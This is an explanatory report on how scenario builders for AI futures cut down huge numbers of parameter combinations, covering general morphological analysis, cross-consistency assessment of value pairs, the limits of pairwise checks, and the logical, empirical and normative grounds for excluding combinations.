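# Ruling out implausible combinations of parameters when building scenarios of AI futures

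## Why do scenarios of the AI future multiply beyond what anyone can examine?

A scenario describes one way the future might go, so that planners can work out in advance how they would respond. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, borrowed the word from Hollywood for his studies of war. The oil company Shell later made scenarios a tool of corporate planning, and climate scientists, governments and AI researchers now use them too. People who write scenarios of the AI future usually start from a list of things they do not know, such as when very capable systems will arrive, how hard it will be to make them safe, and whether the United States and China will race or cooperate. Each of these has several possible outcomes, which combine into far more futures than anyone could read about, let alone plan for. Scenario builders therefore look for futures they can rule out, for example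 by assuming that some uncertainties depend on others, so that certain outcomes do not occur together.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions of "scenario" from a library of planning literature going back to 1967 and counted the words in them. "Future" appeared in 53, and "possible", "plausible" and "consistent" were also among the most common words. In their synthesis, a scenario is a story about the future that deals with forces outside the planner's control, could happen, does not contradict itself, and belongs to a set whose members differ in some way that matters. Their library came mainly from one school, Intuitive Logics, in which groups develop futures through discussion and judge rigour by plausibility. Other schools aim at probable or preferred futures, so some of the agreement among the definitions comes from drawing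 mainly on one school.

A forecast makes a stronger claim than a scenario. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, uses "forecast" only for outcomes that someone considers most likely, and describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". An earlier IPCC chapter, *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, defines a forecast as a projection that someone has branded "most likely". The same account of powerful AI arriving in 2030 could therefore be a scenario or a forecast, depending on whether its writer claims it is the most likely outcome.

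Corin Katzke argued for using scenarios beside forecasts in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024), a review for the research organisation Convergence Analysis. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.) He starts from the claim that nobody forecasts AI well. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI experts, the answers varied widely and changed with the phrasing of the question. Forecasters normally begin from a base rate, the frequency of some outcome among similar past events, but there are no past transitions to transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution). One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that the predictions only narrowly beat chance. A second analysis, of a different set of AI questions, had more favourable results. Katzke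 gives the Brier score on its yes-or-no questions as 0.207, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25.

Katzke relies most on a tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, which put subject experts together with "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. After months of debate, the two groups still had not converged on the risk from AI. The reason may lie more with the participants than with the subject. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a reader quoted Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, as saying he had not noticed anyone there with substantial expertise in machine learning. A panel with more of that expertise might have done better, but Katzke's argument still holds because it assumes only that forecasts of AI are too weak to justify betting everything on one future.

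He proposes testing each strategy against several plausible futures. Ideally a strategy would work in all of them. More often it will work in some and fail in others, and the planner then has to ask which group is more likely. The method therefore still needs forecasting, but the scenarios help to pick the questions worth forecasting. Convergence Analysis built its research programme, AI Clarity, on the same two activities of exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies across them. One of the programme's listed tasks was to generate new scenarios by combining parameters, and at this step the number of scenarios starts to become a problem.

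### Parameters, values and the product rule

A parameter is an uncertain feature of the world that affects the outcome, such as the speed of AI progress. Katzke takes the term "strategic parameter" from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, who uses it only for features that determine which interventions are appropriate, necessary or viable. A value is one of the states a parameter can take, such as "fast" or "slow". A combination consists of one value for every parameter. A scenario is a description of a possible future developed from one combination or a group of similar ones.

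Some parameters come in natural steps, but others, like the number of years until transformative AI, are continuous, and the scenario builder has to divide them into bands. Parameters also differ in how much control people have over them. Whether international safety standards exist is an uncertainty for a small company but a policy choice for a large government. Katzke points out that there is no single correct list of parameters. The number of combinations depends on which parameters the scenario builder chooses and how narrow the bands are.

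The count follows from a simple rule. If there are *n* parameters, and the first has *k*₁ values, the second *k*₂ and so on, then the number of combinations is

N = *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ.

Katzke's smallest worked example has two parameters. The first is the timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across all cognitive work. The economist Anton Korinek had written about three timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about 5. The second is the difficulty of technical safety, for which the AI company Anthropic had separately described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. Crossing the two lists gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, few enough for a patient reader to consider each one.

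Hua and Belfield (2023), in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, asked whether European competition law would still work as AI advances. Katzke counts five parameters in their paper. Four have three values each: the input that matters most to progress (algorithms, computing power or data), the speed of development, the capability of the systems, and the number of leading developers. The fifth has six values and covers whether those developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. Together, the parameters give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. At the high end, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used four parameters with four values each and ten with three, and arrived at 15,116,544 combinations.

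| Source of the parameters | Parameters | Product | Combinations | Working time at one hour per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek's timelines crossed with Anthropic's safety cases | 2 | 3 × 3 | 9 | about a day |
| Hua and Belfield | 5 | 3⁴ × 6 | 486 | about 12 weeks |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ | 15,116,544 | about 7,500 years |

The last column is calculated for a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year. It takes little to get from the second row to the third. No parameter in the largest study has more than four values, but each additional parameter multiplies the number of combinations. A single new three-valued parameter would take Hua and Belfield from 486 combinations to 1,458. When there are already many parameters, even one extra value can add a large number of combinations. Kilian and colleagues report 47 values, but the factors they print add up to 46. If the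 missing value belonged to one of the three-valued parameters, it would add about five million combinations.

Katzke puts the limit for thinking through every combination by hand at roughly four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has. With three values each, four parameters give 81 combinations and six give 729. Questions about AI and existential risk quickly exceed that limit. Timelines, the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), the number of developers, their rivalry and the state of regulation are already five parameters.

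### Taking one parameter at a time

Hua and Belfield assessed separately how each parameter's values would affect enforcement, rather than assessing all 486 combinations. They considered only two parameters together, the nature of the developers and the relationship between them. This reduces the work to 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 judgements, because assessing parameters separately adds their numbers of values instead of multiplying them.

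*Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a short version for the law blog Verfassungsblog, applies the method to six variables, including the technical design of the AI system. Enforcement gets harder as capability rises, because a company with very advanced AI could hide a cartel or the extent of its market power. Faster development also weakens enforcement, because a fine imposed several years later may come after competitors have left the market. Enforcement is easier if computing power is the bottleneck, because regulators can measure it and order a company to divest it. A single dominant developer is easier to pursue than many developers, because its market power is easier to establish. A private company is also subject to the law, while a state may be able to plead immunity.

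Each of these findings holds only if all else is equal, a condition stated in those words for capability and in similar words for the nature of the actor. The condition matters when two findings are combined. If the single dominant developer is a state, for example, the ease of proving dominance is worth little, because the case may never come within the court's jurisdiction. Neither finding is wrong, but a reader who has only the separate findings cannot tell how they combine.

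Katzke calls this a combination effect and illustrates it with the nine-cell grid. Taken separately, AGI in 20 years looks better than AGI in 5, and easy alignment looks better than hard alignment. But the later date may not be better if alignment is easy, because advanced AI might then be a benefit on balance and people might want it sooner. He stresses that the argument is hypothetical and is meant only to show that such effects are possible.

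Assessing parameters separately can hide how they interact, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if alignment is easy, AGI in 5 years is worth +10 and AGI in 20 years +6, while if alignment is hard, they are worth −10 and −2. A planner who thinks easy and hard alignment equally likely, and who looks only at timelines, gets an average of 0 for the early date and +2 for the late one, and so favours delay. That choice is sensible if the planner can learn nothing about alignment. But the averages hide that the early date is better if alignment is easy, and so they also hide the value of finding out how hard alignment is. Separate assessment is safe only when changing one parameter has much the same effect whatever the others are, and someone has to look at the parameters together at least once to know whether that holds.

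Katzke accepts that a small number of scenarios can be enough for a narrow question, such as one about a single actor or field of policy, and he gives Hua and Belfield's paper as an example. He is concerned with larger questions, which involve more parameters and where the interactions between them are a large part of what the planner wants to understand.

### Letting parameters depend on one another

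The product rule counts every combination of values, often including some that are implausible. In Hua and Belfield's scheme, one value for the number of developers is a single clear leader, while some values of another parameter have the leading developers competing with one another. A single clear leader has no rival of comparable strength, so a scenario builder could reasonably drop the combinations that contain both.

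Ruling out combinations is justified by a dependency, an assumed relationship in which the value of one parameter makes values of another more or less credible. Katzke calls this an "inferential relationship". He introduced the idea to explain how Kilian and colleagues got from fifteen million combinations to four scenarios. On his reading, their method assumes relationships between the parameters such that "some combinations of values are plausible, and others not". He saw the same idea in a risk model by Clarke and colleagues, who drew the relationships as a diagram instead of computing with them.

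Unlike taking parameters one at a time, ruling out implausible combinations leaves scenarios with a value for every parameter, so a planner can still see that an early date is good in one setting and disastrous in another. But somebody has to specify how the parameters depend on each other. Katzke took the dependencies in the Kilian study to rest on expert forecasts, and warned that the four scenarios can be trusted as predictions only as far as those forecasts can. This is awkward for Katzke, who had just argued that experts forecast AI badly.

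A reader of the LessWrong version thought the warning too strong, because experts can disagree about the state of the world and still roughly agree about how one thing leads to another. For example, one may expect AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, while both think regulators would be less prepared if it arrived early. A scenario based on what they agree on could then be more reliable than either expert's date, and scenario builders could assign probabilities later.

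Katzke agreed in principle but doubted that experts agree enough about the dynamics. Fourteen parameters form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, so the experts would have to agree on 91 pairwise dynamics. The survey by Grace and colleagues had also shown that experts' answers change with the wording of the question, and the same might happen with questions about dynamics. He wanted data on whether experts converge when the questions are conditional ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Neither side had such data, so the reader's point remains a possibility, though a fairly plausible one, since people often agree on what would follow from an event even when they dispute its date.

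### Fewer, more credible or more useful

Scenario builders may rule out combinations to make their list shorter, more believable, or more useful for a decision. These aims are easy to confuse, but a method can achieve one without the others.

Shortening a list of combinations is easy. A planner could pick ten of Hua and Belfield's 486 combinations at random and read them in an afternoon, but would have no reason to think those ten more plausible than the rest. Carefully removing every implausible combination can still leave too many to examine. If Kilian and colleagues had ruled out 99 per cent of their combinations on excellent grounds, about 151,000 would have remained. Reducing those to a handful takes a further step, such as grouping similar combinations or picking representatives, and the grounds for that step differ from the grounds for calling a combination implausible.

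A planner loses nothing by discarding combinations that violate the assumed dependencies between parameters, provided those dependencies hold. If one of them is false, the planner has discarded a future that could happen, and is unlikely to notice because nobody goes on to examine it. The combinations that remain are not necessarily likely, since a story can be free of contradictions and still have a tiny chance of coming true. Fildes complains in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting* that the literature still leaves it unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories, and he blames the neglect of forecasting in their construction. Ruling out bad combinations does not answer him, because it does not estimate the odds of the remaining futures.

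How useful a scenario is depends on the decision it informs. Two credible combinations that call for the same action count as one scenario for that decision, which is why the definitions that Spaniol and Rowland collected require the scenarios in a set to differ meaningfully. A doubtful combination can also be worth keeping if it would cause enough harm. For example, a competition authority deciding how many engineers to hire gains little from a tenth scenario with slow progress and many companies. It might gain a good deal from one in which a state-backed developer takes the lead within two years, even if most of the authority's staff think that unlikely.

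## How do a few judgements about pairs remove so many combinations?

General morphological analysis (GMA) removes implausible combinations without anyone reading them individually. A group judges pairs of values, such as a short timeline together with a treaty, and a computer deletes every combination that contains a rejected pair. A few judgements can remove many combinations because each pair occurs in a great many of them. Each combination also contains many pairs. With fourteen parameters it contains 91, and it is kept only if the group has rejected none of them.

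### From Zwicky's box to computer-aided GMA

The method goes back to Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at Caltech. Biologists and geologists already used the word "morphology" for the study of form, and in the 1940s Zwicky extended it to problems of any kind. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes how he applied it to telescope design in 1948. He listed the features of a telescope, such as its recording device and the way its optics handle light, and wrote the possible values of each feature in a row. He then circled one value in each row to define one possible telescope. People later called this grid a Zwicky box. In 1962 he did the same for propulsion systems, using six parameters that gave 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations.

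In the telescope study, Zwicky planned to examine every combination, throwing out the impossible ones while keeping an open mind about strange ones that might work. That is feasible only for a small grid. In 1963, Ken Norris, an engineer whose family firm used the method to develop the record-breaking Bluebird cars and hydroplane, suggested that computers might do some of the elimination, so that it would depend less on the engineer's intuition.

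Russell Rhyne adapted the approach to the study of futures and called his version field anomaly relaxation. As *Futures Map* describes it, participants first judge pairs and then check whether each remaining combination makes sense as a whole. Kempf's bachelor's thesis in computer science, *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (2015), cites a 1974 case in which Rhyne reduced 189,000 combinations to fewer than 100. A group can read a hundred combinations in a few days.

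Zwicky and Rhyne worked by hand and judged each pair either possible or impossible. Tom Ritchey, a former research director at the Swedish National Defence Research Agency, has used software for the same work since the mid-1990s. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes the procedure in the most detail.

### How a group works through the pairs

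A group using GMA first agrees on the problem, then chooses the parameters and lists the values each can take. These lists define the full set of combinations. The group then reduces the set through cross-consistency assessment (CCA), in which it judges every pair of values from different parameters.

Ritchey's running example comes from a project for the Swedish rescue services, who wanted to know how well prepared they were for accidents with hazardous materials. The model had five parameters, including the level of planning, the level of training and the equipment available. Four of the parameters had four values and one had three, which gives 768 combinations. For the CCA, the group drew up a table with one cell for each pair of values from different parameters. This came to 144 cells in ten blocks, with one block for each pair of parameters.

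A facilitator with no stake in the outcome leads the group through the table block by block. At each block the group first decides whether the two parameters are directly connected, meaning that at least one value of the first is incompatible with a value of the second. If not, they leave the block blank, and all its pairs count as compatible. Otherwise they take the cells in turn and ask whether the two values can, or should, exist together. The Swedish group thought that a full preparedness plan went very well with broad co-operative training, and marked that cell with a hyphen. They judged a full plan incompatible with only basic education, and marked that cell with an X. Ritchey also uses a K for pairs that are possible but doubtful.

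Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, stresses that judges consider only whether two values are compatible, not whether either causes the other, so each pair needs just one cell. Judges may still use causal arguments to decide whether a pair is compatible.

On its first pass through the table, the group often finds that the parameters need changing. If it judges two neighbouring values the same way against every value of the other parameters, it can merge them. If a value is too broad to judge, the group splits it. If a value is incompatible with every value of some other parameter, no combination containing it can survive, so Ritchey's software makes the group add an option to that other parameter, such as "none of the above". Ritchey calls CCA a "garbage detector" because it exposes vague concepts so quickly, and he counts the first pass as part of designing the model.

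When the table is complete, the computer keeps the combinations that contain no pair marked X. Ritchey estimates that between 1 and 10 per cent of combinations survive in most of these models. Models of the long-term future often keep far more, because people can rarely be confident that something will not happen decades from now. Many AI scenarios look that far ahead, so a group may be left with many combinations simply because it was honest about what it does not know.

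### Counting pairs instead of combinations

The number of pairs to judge is a sum, unlike the number of combinations, which is a product. If there are *k* parameters and parameter *i* has *n*ᵢ values, the sum runs over every two parameters *i* and *j*:

L = Σ *n*ᵢ × *n*ⱼ, for all *i* < *j*.

If each of *k* parameters has *n* values, there are *n*² × *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of values to judge. This number grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the number of combinations, *n*ᵏ, grows exponentially. The table compares the two for the AI studies, Ritchey's rescue model, and Kempf's practice problem, in which four friends plan a holiday by choosing its length, cost, transport and so on.

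| Source of the parameters | Parameters | Pairs to judge | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek's timelines crossed with Anthropic's safety cases | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Hua and Belfield | 5 | 126 | 486 |
| Ritchey, rescue services | 5 | 144 | 768 |
| Kempf, holiday | 6 | 397 | 16,200 |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 981 | 15,116,544 |

With two parameters, each pair is a whole combination, so judging pairs saves no work. Three parameters of three values each give 27 pairs and 27 combinations, so there is still no saving. As more parameters are added, combinations quickly outnumber pairs. At one hour per pair, judging the pairs in Kilian and colleagues' list would take about half a working year, while going through every combination would take 7,500 years.

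Rejecting one pair of values removes every combination that contains both. If there are N combinations in total and the two parameters have *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ possible values, this removes N / (*n*ᵢ × *n*ⱼ) combinations. Kempf's friends think it silly to fly somewhere for a single day, and rejecting that pair removes 16,200 / (5 × 6) = 540 holidays. In Kilian and colleagues' list, rejecting one pair of values from two three-valued parameters would remove 1,679,616 combinations.

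### An example with 81 combinations

A set of scenarios might use four parameters with three values each. The first is the timeline, which is the time until AGI arrives. The second is takeoff speed, which is how fast AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The other two are the number of leading developers and the kind of international treaty that limits them.

| Timeline | Takeoff | Developers | Treaty |
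|---|---|---|---|
| short | slow | one | none |
| medium | moderate | few | voluntary |
| long | fast | many | binding |

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Four parameters form six blocks of nine cells, so there are 54 pairs to judge. Suppose the group finds 51 of them acceptable and rejects these three:

- a short timeline with a slow takeoff
- a fast takeoff with many developers, because the leader would pull away from the rest
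- many developers with a binding treaty, because inspectors could not keep track of them all.

These exclusions are only illustrative, and each is open to objection. For instance, the timeline determines when takeoff starts but not how fast it proceeds, so a takeoff can be both early and gradual without contradiction.

Each of the three rejected pairs appears in 81 / 9 = 9 combinations. That gives a total of 27, but it counts a combination twice if it contains two of the pairs. One combination contains both the short–slow and many–binding pairs: short timeline, slow takeoff, many developers and binding treaty. Three contain both the fast–many and many–binding pairs, one for each timeline. None contains both the short–slow and fast–many pairs, since takeoff cannot be both slow and fast, so none contains all three. The exclusions therefore remove 27 − 1 − 3 = 23 combinations and leave 58.

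If the group applies them in the order listed, the short–slow exclusion removes nine combinations, the fast–many exclusion removes another nine, and the many–binding exclusion removes only five, because the earlier exclusions already removed four of its nine. Kempf found the same diminishing effect in a small experiment on a problem with six parameters of six values each. He randomly marked a given share of the pairs as inconsistent, counted the combinations this removed, and averaged five runs for each share. As the share increased, the number removed rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

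The 58 remaining combinations can also imply conclusions that nobody entered. Suppose a planner is considering futures with a short timeline and many developers. The short timeline rules out a slow takeoff and the many developers rule out a fast one, so takeoff has to be moderate, although the group never ruled out any pairing of timeline and developers. Ritchey calls a reduced set an inference model when people use it this way, fixing some values and seeing which values remain possible for the others.

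A value's share of the surviving combinations does not measure its probability. The value "many developers" appears in 27 of the original 81 combinations, or a third, but in only 10 of the 58 survivors, or about a sixth. Its share drops because of the number of exclusions that happen to involve it, so the drop is not evidence that a world with many developers is unlikely.

The example also shows why Ritchey insists on direct connections. Suppose a judge reasons that a slow takeoff gives many developers time to catch up, that nobody can hold many developers to a binding treaty, and that a slow takeoff therefore rules out a binding treaty. The table already rules out many developers with a binding treaty. If the judge also puts an X against slow takeoff with a binding treaty, the group loses four more combinations, which have a medium or long timeline and only one or a few developers. The judge's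 argument doesn't apply to these, because it depends on there being many developers. Ritchey finds this mistake common among beginners, who look for incompatibilities in every block and end up ruling out possible futures.

### How the result depends on the judges' strictness

A simple model gives an idea of how much depends on the number of pairs a group rejects. Suppose the judges keep each pair at random with probability *p*. A combination of *k* parameters contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs and survives only if the judges keep all of them, which happens with probability *p* raised to that power. Adding this up over all combinations gives the expected number of survivors:

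E = (*n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ) × *p*^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2).

Combinations share pairs, so they tend to survive or disappear together. This makes the number that survive vary more from one random draw to the next but does not change the average.

For the 81 combinations, three rejections out of 54 pairs correspond to *p* = 51/54, and the formula gives 81 × (51/54)⁶, or about 57. The real count was 58. With fourteen parameters the exponent is 91 instead of 6, and small changes in *p* have huge effects. These are the results for Kilian and colleagues' 15,116,544 combinations:

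| Probability of keeping a pair | Pairs rejected, out of 981 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 10 | about 6.1 million |
| 0.95 | about 49 | about 142,000 |
| 0.90 | about 98 | about 1,000 |
| 0.85 | about 147 | about 6 |
| 0.80 | about 196 | about 0.02 |

Two groups could agree on 95% of pairs, yet one could finish with 142,000 scenarios and the other with a thousand. Starting from *p* = 0.95, rejecting ten more of the 981 pairs would cut the expected number to about 54,000. If a study reports only that it reduced millions of combinations to a few hundred, a reader cannot tell whether the subject is tightly constrained or the judges were slightly stricter than another group would have been.

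A rejection rate that suits a small model can also be too high for a large one. Judges who reject a fifth of the pairs in a five-parameter model keep about 11 per cent of the combinations, close to the top of Ritchey's usual range. If they reject the same share in a fourteen-parameter model, they should expect no combinations to remain. To keep a tenth of the combinations in the larger model, they could reject only about one pair in forty.

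The formula is a poor predictor for any particular study, though, because real judges do not reject pairs at random. Ritchey observes that when parameters run along a scale, the rejected pairs cluster in opposite corners of a block, where a high value of one parameter is paired with a low value of the other. Some combinations then fail several tests, while others fail none.

Suppose that four parameters each have three values, running from low to high, and that the judges reject low with high in every block, which makes 12 rejections out of 54. If the rejections fell at random, the formula would predict about 18 survivors. But 31 of the 81 combinations survive, because every combination that does not mix low and high is still allowed. With fourteen such parameters, the formula predicts far less than one survivor, while the true number is 32,767.

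Kempf's holiday problem also kept more combinations than the formula predicts. He rejected 43 of the 397 pairs, and 4,641 combinations remained, compared with about 2,900 under the formula, probably because his rejections were clustered. Judges who cluster their rejections on a few bad fits will usually keep more combinations than the table suggests. But the table's main warning still applies to them, because each extra rejection can remove a large share of the remaining combinations, especially if it falls where they had not yet rejected any pairs.

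### Where checking pairs falls short

Computer scientists call this a constraint satisfaction problem. It consists of variables, a list of values for each, and constraints on which values may occur together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. In GMA the parameters are the variables, and the table from the CCA supplies the constraints. If *R*ᵢⱼ is the set of pairs of values the group allows for parameters *i* and *j*, a combination (*v*₁, …, *v*ₖ) survives exactly when (*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) belongs to *R*ᵢⱼ for every *i* < *j*.

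Software can use this structure to avoid listing every combination. It builds each combination one value at a time and abandons it as soon as it contains a rejected pair. In the 81-combination example, once the software has paired a short timeline with a slow takeoff, it can skip all nine ways of filling in the remaining parameters.

Judgements about pairs can rule out every combination, even when each value is compatible with at least one value of every other parameter. Say three AI companies each need an exclusive contract with a cloud provider, and there are only two providers. Any two companies can choose different providers, but that leaves none for the third. The computer would return an empty list, so the group would at least notice and look for the cause.

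An impossible combination is harder to notice when it passes every pairwise test. Suppose a model has three parameters, each showing whether a different developer holds more than 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Any two developers could hold 45 per cent each, so the judges have no reason to reject any pair. But all three can't be above 40 per cent, because together they would hold more than 120 per cent of the total. CCA keeps the impossible combination along with the seven possible ones.

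Three developers cannot each have more than 40 per cent of the computing power, but the group cannot rule out only that combination by rejecting a pair. If they reject developers A and B both being above 40 per cent, they also rule out the possible combination in which A and B are above 40 per cent and C is below. The constraint involves all three shares at once, so a table of pairs cannot express it. The group could instead replace the three parameters with a single one for how computing power is divided, and list only the possible divisions. That works well for three developers, but the parameter would need many values for ten.

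Kempf found a similar case in his holiday example. A stay of one to two weeks can cost between €250 and €500, an all-inclusive hotel can cost that much for a weekend, and people do spend one to two weeks in all-inclusive hotels. But one to two weeks in an all-inclusive hotel is implausible at that price. Rejecting this triple would remove 108 of the original 16,200 combinations, though the pairwise check had already removed all but 18 of those for other reasons.

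He decided against checking all triples, then all groups of four, and so on. After the pairwise check, there were still 1,958 possible triples, 5,645 groups of four and 8,152 groups of five, but only 4,641 whole combinations. Reading the combinations directly would have been quicker than going through the groups of four. Instead he picked out the trios of parameters that seemed likely to produce implausible triples, most of them involving cost. He judged 678 triples and rejected 144 as implausible, which cut the 4,641 combinations by more than 60 per cent, to 1,786.

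Kempf admits that his holiday example suits this extra check unusually well because its parameters are closely linked. He expects few troublesome triples where a group has chosen parameters that hardly overlap. Parameters of the AI future are often closely linked too, particularly when several of them draw on one limited quantity such as computing power, money or skilled staff. Kilian and colleagues' list contains 12,856 triples of values, too many to judge with care, but only 364 trios of parameters. A group could go through those 364 in a few days, mark the trios that draw on the same limited quantity, and judge only the triples of values within them.

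## On what grounds is a combination ruled out?

A judge who marks two values with an X may think that they contradict each other, that they could not occur together in the real world, or that nobody should want them together. The computer deletes the same combinations whatever the reason, but the reason matters later, when someone asks what evidence would justify restoring them. Cheaper chips, for example, could make an infeasible future feasible, but they would not resolve a contradiction between two definitions. Ritchey tells groups to write down their reasons during the session, because people soon forget or confuse them. Clients will also want to know why the group rejected one pair and whether it really believes another could happen.

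### Logical, empirical and normative constraints

Ritchey divides the constraints in a CCA into formal, empirical and normative ones. Formal constraints follow from the meaning of the values alone. For example, a model of Swedish bomb-shelter policy from the mid-1990s included the option of building only in the largest cities and the aim of giving everybody in Sweden the same quality of shelter, which are logically incompatible. Ritchey defends keeping such contradictions in the model, though some modellers see them as a sign of badly chosen parameters and would remove them before the CCA. In this case, one parameter came from a feasibility study and the other from a government programme, so the contradiction exposed a real disagreement between the two. Formal contradictions usually make up only a small share of the constraints in a model.

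Empirical constraints come from what we know about the world, such as the laws of nature, the state of technology or the limits on resources. In a study at an earthquake research centre in Kobe, Japan, the modellers crossed types of hazard with ways of reducing risk. They marked earthquakes as incompatible with prevention, although good building codes can reduce the damage. Ritchey adds that nobody can prevent earthquakes "yet", so even this exclusion could become outdated. The modellers put question marks next to the neighbouring pairs so that they could discuss where the boundary lay.

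Normative constraints concern what people ought to do, and Ritchey separates practical ones from ethical ones. The fire chiefs in his rescue-service project raised a practical objection when they said that the state could supply specialised equipment to almost any station, but that doing so without training was bad policy. An ethical objection came up in workshops for an education ministry in Asia, where the group listed everything schools might assess in students, including moral values. Ritchey kept that option in the model despite the doubts about it. He thought that if it turned out to have no acceptable use, the model should show that.

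### Other grounds that scenario builders use

People also drop combinations because they expect one parameter's value to prevent another's, because the combinations are improbable or irrelevant to the decision, or simply to keep the number manageable. Ritchey's division does not list these reasons separately. The longer classification and the tests in the table below are this report's own.

A causal expectation is a belief that one value needs something that another value rules out. For example, an analyst might expect strong international rules only after a serious accident, and so reject any scenario that has such rules but no accident. Ritchey allows causal arguments in a CCA, so a group could enter this expectation as an empirical constraint. But it is weaker than the point about earthquakes, because it assumes that nothing else could lead to strong rules. A single counterexample can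 weaken it, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed one there.

Low probability alone is a poor reason to rule out a combination. If all of Kilian and colleagues' fifteen million combinations were equally likely, a planner who rejected everything improbable would have nothing left. It is more useful to compare a pair's probability with what it would be if the two values were independent. Suppose a judge gives a 10 per cent chance to a lone inventor building the first advanced AI, and a 50 per cent chance to today's methods being enough. If the two are independent, the pair has a 5 per cent chance. A judge who gives the pair only 0.5 per cent has found a dependency, whereas one who gives it 5 per cent merely thinks a lone inventor is unlikely, which is no reason to reject the pair.

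The estimate is also unreliable when the knowledge behind it is weak, and Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, warn against dismissing an extreme outcome as improbable in that case. Ritchey doesn't make clear how improbable a pair must be to be ruled out. He describes empirical incompatibilities as "impossible or highly improbable", but his table of marks gives "unlikely or far-fetched" pairs a K, which keeps them in. Each group therefore has to decide which pairs are merely unlikely and which are highly improbable.

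Leaving out a combination because it is irrelevant, or to keep the set manageable, doesn't show that it couldn't happen. The UK Government Office for Science combined six uncertainties in *AI Scenarios 2030* and wrote up five futures that it calls "internally coherent" and "contrasting". Even two values per uncertainty would give 64 combinations, so most were never written up, but that isn't evidence that they were incoherent. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank that also published some of its exclusions, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* "not only for plausibility" but also as varied starting points for policy.

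| Ground | What would justify it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | Written definitions that cannot both be true of the same future | A change to either definition |
| Empirical constraint | Observations showing that something in the world prevents the pair | A new technology, or a case where both occurred |
| Normative constraint | A stated goal or principle, held by people who can choose the outcome | A change of goal, or a finding that the outcome is outside their control |
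| Causal expectation | Evidence for the mechanism and against other routes | One credible alternative route |
| Low probability | A well-founded estimate that the values coincide far less often than unrelated values would | Better data, or signs that the estimate rested on weak knowledge |
| Irrelevance to the decision | A check that the combination calls for no action of its own | A different decision or a different user |
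| Manageable number | A check that the chosen combinations represent the rest | An omitted combination that needs a response of its own |

### Inconsistent, implausible, improbable, undesirable

Judges often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, sets out a ladder that separates three of them. The lowest level is logical possibility, which requires only that something be free of contradiction. A perpetual-motion machine is logically possible but breaks the laws of nature. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan breaks no law of nature, but it is not technically possible because nobody could build one. Feasibility comes next and also depends on money, time, infrastructure and law. Nordmann calls a scenario plausible if it is feasible, people can imagine it fairly easily, and they would not be terribly surprised if it happened. Public transport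 by horse-drawn bus is feasible, since cities once had it, but it is not plausible today. Probability comes last, because people estimate the odds only of things they already take seriously.

Consistency is the minimum requirement for a combination, and an implausible combination can still meet it. For example, one AI company could stay far ahead of all others for fifty years without any contradiction, but most people would find that hard to believe. A combination can also be plausible but improbable, since almost any fully specified future is improbable.

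Whether a future is desirable is a separate question from whether it is plausible. Kilian and colleagues asked respondents to rate the likelihood and impact of each value. Of the four kinds of race dynamics, an arms race received the highest likelihood rating, at 67 out of 100. Its impact rating of 86 was the second highest of any value. A group that left out arms races because they are dangerous would discard the kind of race dynamics that these respondents thought most likely.

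Nordmann allows social acceptability to affect feasibility. He counts breeding people for their organs as infeasible, although it is technically possible. This is compatible with keeping preferences out of feasibility judgments, because a prediction that society will refuse something is a factual claim, unlike a judge's own normative view that society ought to refuse it.

Scenario researchers have not agreed on how to define plausibility. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* distinguishes it from probability, consistency and desirability, and calls a scenario sufficiently plausible if enough evidence supports it for people to consider it "occurrable". *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) notes that the literature treats plausibility as necessary but not sufficient for a good scenario, but has no consensus on what it means. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014)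 argues that the field has wrongly treated plausibility and probability as an either/or choice, and recommends combining them in more varied ways.

Whatever definition the researchers choose, participants may not follow it. Derbyshire and colleagues showed 264 people diagrams of the forces behind Covid deaths and house prices in the UK, gave them a current figure for each, and asked for a high and a low future value. Depending on the group, the instructions asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values. For Covid deaths, the ranges under "plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly. For house prices, which started from a median of about £264,000, the average range was roughly £76,000 under "probable", £91,000 under "plausible" and £193,000 under "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was statistically significant but small.

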